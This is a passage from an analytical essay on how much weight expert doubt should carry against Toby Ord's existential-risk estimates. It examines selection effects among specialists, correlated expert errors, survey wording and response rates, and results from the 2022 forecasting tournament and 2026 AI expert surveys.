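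The odds rule can show how much evidence the silence provides. Suppose authors who take extinction seriously would leave it out of such a report 70 percent of the time, because nobody asked about it, and authors who don't would leave it out 98 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of disbelief is then 98 divided by 70, or 1.4, which is very weak evidence. If the officials had asked for the worst outcome the research could lead to, authors who took extinction seriously might have left it out only 10 percent of the time, and the ratio would be nearly 10. What the authors were asked to write about therefore matters more than the report's length or authority.

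People sometimes keep quiet about a risk on purpose. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers of the 2022 tournament kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of its main part because they feared that written discussion would spread dangerous information. Participants gave their probabilities in separate surveys, without reasons. Someone who read only the tournament's written arguments might conclude that these questions had never come up.

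People can easily mistake missing data on expert concern for evidence that experts are unconcerned. *We don't know how concerned experts are* argues that nobody has good data on expert concern, but its author then says in the comments that virtually none of the people who worry about engineered pandemics worry about existential risk. The post describes only one of its three surveys as asking about extinction, and the biologists in that survey put the risk at about 1 percent. The author may be right about the wider field, but the surveys don't show it.

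Experts who flatly deny a claim may also have a different period in mind. Ord's estimate covers about eighty years. If the risk were constant, a total of 1 in 30 would mean a risk of about 1 in 240 in the first decade. If the risk doubled every decade, the first decade's share would be only about 1 in 7,500. A specialist could therefore call a catastrophe in the next ten years extremely unlikely and still agree with Ord's estimate.

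A forum commenter made this point about Lentzos. On the commenter's reading, she thinks the scenarios that worry effective altruist funders are extremely unlikely in the near term, and the funders agree but are more concerned about later decades. The same caution applies to more recent reports. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away reassured that bioweapons are hard to make and that near-term AI may change this less than people expect. The interviews are useful evidence about the next few years, but a critic who extended them to 2100 would have to argue that the obstacles are permanent. Some might be, such as terrorists' lack of interest in weapons they can't control, but laboratory work is less likely to remain as difficult for eighty years.

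### How people come to be experts

Asking only people who have studied the exact question can skew the answer, because people choose what to study. In *Is my view contrarian?*, Luke Muehlhauser starts with the example of his own atheism. Most scholars who specialise in arguments about whether God exists disagree with him, while most philosophers and physicists in general are atheists. But someone who doesn't believe in God is unlikely to spend a career on those arguments, and nearly all the believers among the specialists believed before they had heard them. Muehlhauser admits that choosing between the two groups begins to look arbitrary.

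Specialists can be far more worried than their field as a whole simply because worried people are more likely to specialise. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 biologists, 100 have a first impression that engineered pandemics could end civilisation and 900 do not. If one in five of the worried biologists specialises in the subject, and one in a hundred of the others does, there will be 20 worried specialists and 9 unworried ones. About 70 percent of the specialists will then say that the danger is serious, compared with 10 percent of biologists overall, even if nobody learned anything from specialising.

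Muehlhauser thinks the long-term effects of human-level AI will most likely be extremely bad, but a survey of the 100 most cited authors in AI suggested that they were more hopeful. His impression was that these researchers know current methods well but have usually read and thought little about the long term. The people who have thought about it hold no standard credential and have no special record of predicting such things. They may also expect human-level AI too early, because people who thought it was far off would have worked on something else. Pandemics present the same choice between people who know the field and people who have thought about the extreme risk. Most virologists have probably never had a professional reason to estimate the chance of human extinction, and those who have estimated it were often worried already.

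A commenter under Muehlhauser's post objected that his argument about religion also applies to AI. People who don't fear AI won't spend their careers on its dangers, the commenter argued, so the opinions of ordinary AI researchers should count. Another replied that parents teach children about God long before they can weigh any arguments, but nobody grows up fearing unfriendly AI, so a person who believes in the danger must have met the arguments for it first. A third offered the *Terminator* films as a counterexample. The second commenter still identified the important question, which is whether the specialists held their view before they examined the evidence. Someone who began work on pandemics expecting to find little danger, and became alarmed, is more informative than someone who was alarmed from the start. So is someone who began worried and stopped worrying after looking into it,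 but such people tend to leave the field, and then nobody counts them among its experts.

Skeptics are self-selected too. A scholar who chooses to write about the myths surrounding a threat probably already suspected exaggeration, so self-selection weakens both the King's College paper and the work of Ord's allies as evidence.

Surveys also select for certain experts. The organisers of the 2022 tournament looked for experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. *We don't know how concerned experts are* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute invited 1,500 people with relevant experience to take a 2025 survey and received 46 completed responses. The institute had warned that the survey would take 5 to 15 hours. People willing to spend that long are unlikely to be typical, although it isn't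 obvious whether they would be more or less worried than their colleagues.

Even expert groups that seem similar can hold very different views. Muehlhauser cites two polls, taken two years apart at conferences on the foundations of quantum physics, that asked when a useful quantum computer would exist. At one conference nobody chose 50 to 100 years, and at the other 21 percent did.

When Muehlhauser can't find an obvious and fairly trustworthy group of experts, he stops trying to decide whether his view goes against them and stays very uncertain about it. A critic of Ord could reasonably do the same, dropping the phrase "most experts" but keeping whatever individual experts have shown about particular stages.

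### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a critic found a large group of experts who had considered the right question and were not self-selected. Their agreement could still be weak evidence if they had all relied on the same source. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Although each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

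He proves this with likelihood ratios. Let one expert, X, say that the risk is low, and let another, Y, agree. The two opinions together have the ratio

(ratio for X alone) × P(Y agrees if X is right) / P(Y agrees if X is wrong)

A blind follower agrees in both cases, so the fraction is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement supports X's view only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y checks the reasoning, and would agree 90 percent of the time when X is right but only 30 percent when X is wrong, the fraction is 3, and Y's agreement triples the odds that X is right.

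Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the general principle is not always true and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is sound when the fraction is exactly 1. In practice it may seldom be, since followers usually choose whom to follow, and if they are any good at choosing, the size of an expert's following is evidence about the expert. Worsnip reports a similar reply by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who finds it implausible that experts show no independence at all, because they check each other's work at least to some extent. So in most fields the practical question is how independent the experts are.

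A simple formula gives a rough idea. Suppose n experts each estimate some quantity, and their errors have the same variance, σ². Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, so that r = 0 means the errors are unrelated and r = 1 means everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the group is equivalent:

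m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 experts and r = 0.5, this comes to 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. Four such experts already count as 1.6, so the other sixteen add only 0.3. However many experts the critic recruits, the total stays below 1/r, which here is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits in detail, mainly for normally distributed errors. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, say that an extra expert usually adds very little when their errors correlate with those of the existing experts.

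The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, that their errors average out to zero over many questions, and that the listener takes a plain average. Real groups break these assumptions. Three co-authors share more with each other than with a stranger in another country, and some experts are better than others. A field may also lean consistently in one direction, and then adding members makes the average more stable but no closer to the truth. Since estimates of existential risk range from 1 in 30 down to 1 in 10 million or less, it makes more sense to apply the formula to log odds than to probabilities.

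A larger difficulty is that nobody knows r, the degree to which the experts' *mistakes* go together. Agreement alone can't reveal it, because experts who are all correct also agree. Measuring it would require many past questions with known answers, and there are none about existential catastrophe. A reader can only guess at r from signs such as shared training, shared sources and membership of the same research centre. The guess matters a lot, because twenty experts count as about 7 if r is 0.1 but as barely more than 1 if it is 0.9.

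Goldman argues that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent, and says that he would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. The formula illustrates the effect of independence. Five experts whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent experts, nearly twice the equivalent number for the twenty experts at 0.5. For Thorstad's purposes, independent estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 from a handful of specialists in different countries and disciplines would be stronger evidence than a long list of signatures from one research community.

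## Finding out what the experts believe

A critic who wants experts' estimates has to look in surveys, because people can be wrong about what their colleagues think. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and guessed one another's. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Someone who asks a worried specialist what the field believes may therefore hear too high a number.

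### How to read a survey of probabilities

Survey headlines can also mislead. In June 2026 a team at MIT published the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk from AI. IDM's article on the study, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, reports that they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. That same month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel finished answering a similar-sounding question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1 percent if AI progresses rapidly and 0.08 percent if it progresses slowly.

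Much of the difference probably comes from how each survey defined "catastrophe". The MIT team counted anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Institute counted only events that killed more than 10 percent of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years. When it asked about smaller disasters, its panel gave much higher figures, with the median expert seeing a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

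A survey's results also depend on whom it invites and how many of them answer. Only 46 of 1,500 people completed the 2025 survey, for example. A low response rate does little harm if people were too busy to answer, but it skews the results badly if they ignored the invitation because they thought the topic was silly.

Some surveys ask experts how likely disaster is under a certain condition, such as "if AI progress is rapid." A reader who drops the condition will overstate how worried the experts are. Similarly, a 10 percent chance of complications from an operation adds little to a patient's overall risk if he is unlikely to have the operation.

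The median can also hide a deep split. Suppose five of nine experts put a risk at 0.1 percent and the other four put it at 20 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, although nearly half the group is very worried, and the arithmetic mean is about 9 percent. If one of the five joined the four, the median would jump to 20 percent. So a reader needs to know how widely the answers varied, especially when the critic argues that almost nobody agrees with the proponent.

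### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament, called in full the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), is still the usual baseline for expert opinion on these risks. Ord's book was part of the reason for it. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and one of the organisers, says that many people were citing Ord's table, which contained one person's forecasts, and that the organisers wanted to know whether other experts would give similar numbers.

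The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risk in general. In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. In the second, they revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers merged the two kinds of team in the third stage, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote about five million words explaining their answers, but four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

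Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers rewarded other things. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* mentions rewards for persuading other participants, predicting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and guessing what others would forecast. The organisers call this last method reciprocal scoring, and they used it for questions about the years after 2030. In a post on the tournament's AI forecasts, Rose Hadshar and the Institute report that participants who did better on reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts with the best scores had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all 29 who answered. However, the superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters thought, which may only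 mean that they are a small group who talk to each other a lot.

The table shows the main results for the period up to 2100, all as medians. Extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left, and a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. The first column gives the figures for experts in the relevant field, or for all the experts where the row covers every cause.

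| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% |
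| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about some risks but not all. Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other causes unrelated to human activity, for which there is a historical record, at about 0.004 percent. They also nearly agreed about catastrophes from natural pathogens. They differed most on extinction from engineered pathogens, the subject of Ord's disputed estimate, where the experts' figure was a hundred times higher than the superforecasters'.

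People often misreport these numbers. Karger himself once gives the AI figures in the interview as 6 percent and 1 percent, which are the figures for all causes. Hadshar's post swaps the sizes of the two groups. The IDM article gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as near 3 percent and leaves out the superforecasters, who were the larger group and whose estimate was about an eighth of that.

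The expert figures also depend on how the organisers found their experts. Some came through *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call on the Effective Altruism Forum that asked interested people to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Of the experts, 42 percent had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and 44 percent had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. Attending a meetup doesn't commit anyone to an opinion, but the organisers themselves think their biorisk experts were probably more worried than, for instance, people at a global health security conference. The experts' medians are therefore more likely to be too high than too low as estimates of what their fields believe.

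The sample is especially thin for pandemics. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* counts 14 biorisk experts at the start of the tournament, eight of them graduate students and one a professor. Only seven answered the final survey, which produced the 1 percent. Even if those seven had been a random sample of their field, their median would be a very rough guide to the field's. The field's true median would have about a 98 percent chance of lying between their lowest and highest answers, and an 87.5 percent chance of lying between their second-lowest and second-highest. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report on whether the benefits of science outweigh its dangers, nevertheless treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, while noting that this doesn't make them correct.

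The biorisk experts' answers are also odd. They gave a much higher chance of extinction than the superforecasters did, but they expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory leaks by 2050 and fewer biological attacks that kill over 100,000 people, with a median forecast of zero such attacks. The post suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes, or that the experts were thinking of routes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The extinction question also ran for fifty years longer. Still, the mismatch is some reason to doubt that the 1 percent is a considered judgement about how a pandemic could end humanity.

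### Expert opinion on AI in 2026

There are newer figures for AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel periodically answers a new set of questions from the Institute, and the ninth set, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Institute described a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The panel then estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity.

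| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians, and the Institute's post gives no figure without the condition attached. A reader can get a rough one by averaging the two columns, weighted by how likely each scenario is. For example, someone who agreed with both medians for 2100, and gave rapid progress one chance in four and slow progress the other three, would put the risk at

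0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

Progress might also fall somewhere between the two scenarios. The risk would then presumably fall between 2 and 10 percent as well.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave an unconditional 12 percent chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100. The 2026 panel's median is lower even on the assumption of rapid progress. This suggests that the tournament's AI experts were unusually worried. It doesn't show that experts have become less worried since then, because the two groups are different people and the 2022 figure came from only 30 experts.

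A much larger survey points the other way. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business paper Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2023. About 10 percent responded, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before the results were published.

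The researchers estimated the chance that future progress in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Their median estimate was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and their mean was 18.3 percent. This outcome is close to Ord's idea of an existential catastrophe, and the question had no deadline, so these estimates should be higher than estimates of extinction by 2100.

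The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. In the pooled answers to three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. In the 2023 survey, that share was between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 percent for years and then jump to 10 when the share of respondents answering 10 or more rises by a few percentage points. The spread of answers is more informative than the median. These researchers disagreed a lot, with 26 percent of them giving a probability of at least 25 percent.

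The main problem is the 90 percent who didn't answer. The survey shows only that about 760 of the nearly 20,000 people invited, or 4 percent, put the risk at 10 percent or more. Most of those who didn't answer were presumably just busy, but some stayed away because of the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions, because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who expect disaster. If others declined for the same reason, worried researchers are overrepresented in the answers. The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026),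 a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Such researchers expect powerful AI soon, which could make them more or less afraid of it.

### How the question changes the answer

Dietterich's complaint is about the wording, and wording can have a huge effect on estimates of low probabilities. The XPT's organisers discovered this when they asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

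In a follow-up survey, the organisers first showed the same people ten examples of probabilities written as odds, such as a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a random newborn becoming US president. The organisers then asked them to fill in the missing number in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The first figure is 750,000 times lower than the same group's estimate of 5 percent.

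The cause of the drop is unclear because the organisers changed two things at once. Writing a probability as "1 in X" may make small numbers easier to express. But the examples, several of which were tiny probabilities, also gave people something to copy. An experiment that showed the same examples as percentages would separate the two effects.

The public's second, lower answer is at least as hard to believe as its first, so a critic has little reason to treat it as the real one. The tournament's experts and superforecasters both gave about 1 in 25,000 for extinction from asteroids and other natural causes alone, which is 600 times higher than the public's 1 in 15 million for all causes together. More likely, most people have no stable number in mind for such an event and write down whatever seems small in the format they are using.

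The format may affect experts too. One of the Institute's employees thought that it probably affected them less, since most had already thought about these risks, and that superforecasters were more used to handling probabilities. That sounds plausible, but even a much smaller effect would be large. If the format moved the AI experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3 percent would become 0.03 percent. Karger admits that forecasters don't know how to elicit probabilities this low. Most of the evidence on how to elicit probabilities well comes from questions where the right answer is between 20 and 80 percent.

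Different wordings of the AI Impacts question have had much less effect. According to the *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions, one of which is limited to the next hundred years. In 2023 the median answer to each version was 5 or 10 percent. But respondents give a percentage in all three versions, and the versions describe much the same event, so comparing them can't show whether a different format would have produced a far lower number.

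Respondents to the same survey also gave inconsistent forecasts about automation. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. It's hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 56 years before they could do every job. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors can't fully explain the gap either, though they think differences in definitions and wording contributed.

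Some surveys ask what people worry about instead of asking for a probability. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London put such a question to over 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that few were concerned about an existential threat. The AI Impacts result doesn't necessarily contradict this. A researcher could believe that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster and still mention disinformation or job losses first, because those seem more likely or are already happening.

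The end date can matter just as much. After the tournament, the Institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. When both groups considered the next 1,000 years and a wider range of outcomes, including AI causing the population to fall by half, the worried group gave 40 percent and the skeptics gave 30 percent. Much of the skeptics' doubt may have been about timing.

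### What "most experts doubt it" means in numbers

Most experts doubt Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics only if more than half of them give a lower one. More than half of the biorisk experts in the XPT did. The median of the seven answers was 1 percent, so at least four people gave 1 percent or less.

But the disagreement was modest, as one of Thorstad's forum critics pointed out. Ord's 3.3 percent covers a hundred years, and if the risk is constant, it comes to about 2.6 percent by 2100, even before allowing for his broader definition of the event. The median expert was therefore within a factor of three of Ord, the same margin Ord allows for his own figures. His estimate is high for this group but not an outlier.

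The superforecasters were deeply skeptical. Their median of 0.01 percent is about 260 times lower than Ord's figure for the same period and 100 times lower than the experts' median, so their estimate is the outlier if the seven experts are the standard. A critic can fairly say that most superforecasters in the tournament thought Ord's number far too high. Whether that should count for more than the opinion of the seven experts depends on which group is more reliable. The two groups did about equally well on the tournament's short-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

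The 2026 panel provides some indirect evidence against Ord. Assuming rapid AI progress, its median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI. That leaves very roughly 5 percent for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, although subtracting medians is not exact. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics alone would take up half of that, and it is for an outcome much worse than the death of one person in ten. But the panelists are experts on AI, and some may have counted a pandemic that AI helped to start as an AI catastrophe.

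Expert doubt is harder to find when the subject is AI. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent over the next hundred years, which matches the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, though the survey question had no end date. The tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. The claim that most experts doubt a 10 percent risk from AI is therefore true of both tournament groups, but the larger survey doesn't show that it is true of researchers. About a quarter of the survey's respondents support even an estimate of 25 percent, so that estimate is a minority view within the normal range.

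Some estimates of AI risk are still far above the rest. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". Assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills only a tenth of humanity, over a period more than twice as long. Hinton is an outlier on these figures, though he knows the field as well as anyone.

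The low end has outliers too. Hadshar's post lists an estimate by a writer named Fodor that puts the probability of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005 percent, which is 760 times lower than the superforecasters' median, although it covers a longer period. Seven of the 163 tournament participants who answered the question put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. They may have been rounding. If they meant it, no evidence could change their minds, since no likelihood ratio can raise odds of zero.

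Thorstad's own estimate is among the low ones. If his figure for the total risk is a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6, it is about 1 in 600, or 0.17 percent. The median superforecaster gave 1 percent for extinction alone, and the median expert gave 6 percent. Thorstad's figure is therefore about 36 times lower than the median expert's, while Ord's is about 3 times higher. Thorstad can still defend a low number by appealing to base rates, but if departing from these experts creates a burden of argument, his burden is heavier than Ord's.

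## Checking how reliable expert doubt is

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters and the biorisk experts gave median estimates of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen that differed by a factor of a hundred, so at least one group was wrong by a factor of ten or more. A critic who relies on the lower figure needs some reason to trust the people who gave it. Nobody can check either group against past extinctions, but psychologists have studied when experts' judgement deserves trust, and there are historical cases where experts doubted a danger or a discovery and later turned out to be right or wrong.

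### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his career studying errors in judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled judgment of fire commanders and nurses, expected to disagree about when to trust experts but found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must contain regular patterns, so that present signs indicate what will happen next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those patterns through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback can be accurate only if the task is predictable.

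Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because they have seen many such babies and have learned each time whether they were right. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback but have hardly any patterns to learn, since share prices already reflect the public information that could predict them. Long-range political forecasting is no better. After fifteen years of research, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts were no more accurate at it than untrained newspaper readers.

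An existential catastrophe meets neither condition. Nobody has seen the signs that come before one, and no expert has called one unlikely and then learned that they were wrong. The feedback people do get is misleading. Everyone who predicted that humanity would survive the past decade was right, but humanity would have had about a 90 percent chance of surviving it even if the risk had been 1 in 100 every year.

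An expert's confidence isn't a good guide to reliability either. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how consistent a person's information is rather than how good it is, so weak, redundant evidence can make people very sure. A specialist who firmly dismisses a risk isn't necessarily more reliable than one who hesitates.

Their paper is about intuition, but experts can also calculate. If a specialist can show her reasoning, others can check it, and she doesn't need a record of past extinctions. A bare number in a survey is much closer to an intuition. The tournament's forecasts of extinction from pathogens came without reasons, so nobody can check the thinking behind either group's number.

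### What experts may still know

People can be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse with signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman is especially interested in professionals who take knowledge that works well for one purpose and use it for another, often without noticing they have moved beyond their skill.

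When a virologist says that a certain virus is hard to grow, or that a published method omits an important step, she is talking about work whose results she sees within weeks. Her doubt on these points therefore deserves a lot of weight. She has no such experience of the last two stages on the path to Ord's catastrophe, in which defences fail almost everywhere and the survivors never recover.

Doubt about a single stage can still greatly lower the total probability. If specialists show that making the pathogen is ten times less likely over the whole period than a proponent assumed, the probability of that route falls by a factor of ten, even if they know nothing about the other stages. Their doubt is strongest as evidence when they would have noticed evidence for the claim and changed their minds if it were true.

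### How the tournament's forecasters have done so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises a September 2025 study of the tournament's short-term forecasts. By then, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier research, found surprisingly few studies that compare the two. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals also performed about equally well. So on this evidence, a critic can't prefer the superforecasters' estimate on the grounds that they are more accurate.

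Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

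This result is common when the patterns are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared professionals with formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from their consistency, whereas people given the same case twice often give two answers. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that simple methods also did well in the tournament because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

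Questions about unlikely events favour forecasters who ignore rare dangers. Suppose a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2 percent every year and another says zero. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and lower scores are better. In a quiet year the first forecaster scores 0.0004 and the second scores 0. There is a two in three chance that the first twenty years will all be quiet, in which case the second forecaster will have the better record. When the disaster happens, the first scores 0.96 for that year, the second scores 1, and the ranking reverses. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are very low P(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable* compared this to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller. Another participant replied that superforecasters still have some of the most clearly transferable skills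 for predicting rare events, which may be true but can't be established from three quiet years.

The largest errors were about AI. Participants had forecast how well the best systems would do on three standard tests and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
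|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the results were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models were improving, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have missed all of them. Together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single result, with a combined ratio of perhaps 2 to 4.

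The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts just expected more change than the superforecasters did, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. Knowing whether biotechnology will progress more like language models or more like green hydrogen would help us assess Ord's estimate, but we can't learn that from these results.

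The superforecasters' errors about AI weaken their doubt about AI risk somewhat. People who expect slow progress will expect less danger by 2100, and part of their reason for expecting slow progress has turned out to be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment with similar results, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers had improved, as expected with yearly feedback, but the superforecasters' guesses were still too low. However, test scores don't measure whether a very capable AI would kill everyone, and these errors have little relevance to pandemic risk.

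*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for better forecasting tournaments, says that debates about long-term risk tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the conflicting claims. Short-term accuracy might have provided one, but when the Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100, all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate forecasters gave neither lower nor higher estimates than the others, so their forecasts don't strengthen a critic's case. The people who were best at guessing other people's forecasts, by contrast, had given lower estimates. Accuracy could still be weakly linked to risk estimates, because 38 questions, many of them related, measure one person's skill only roughly. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

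### Atomic energy and the ozone layer

The best-known case of failed expert doubt is from September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk reviewing 25 years of work on turning one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, records his warning that anyone who hoped to get power from such work was talking "the merest moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper. Soon afterwards, while crossing a London street, he realised that an element which gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction. Physicists had one running in Chicago nine years later.

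Some writers have defended Rutherford. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, calls his remark perfectly reasonable in context, because he was discussing protons fired from a new accelerator, which is a hopelessly inefficient way to get energy. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says that he knew better than anyone how much energy the nucleus held, and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. But Rutherford also said he believed people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent, which is a much broader claim than one about a single kind of accelerator.

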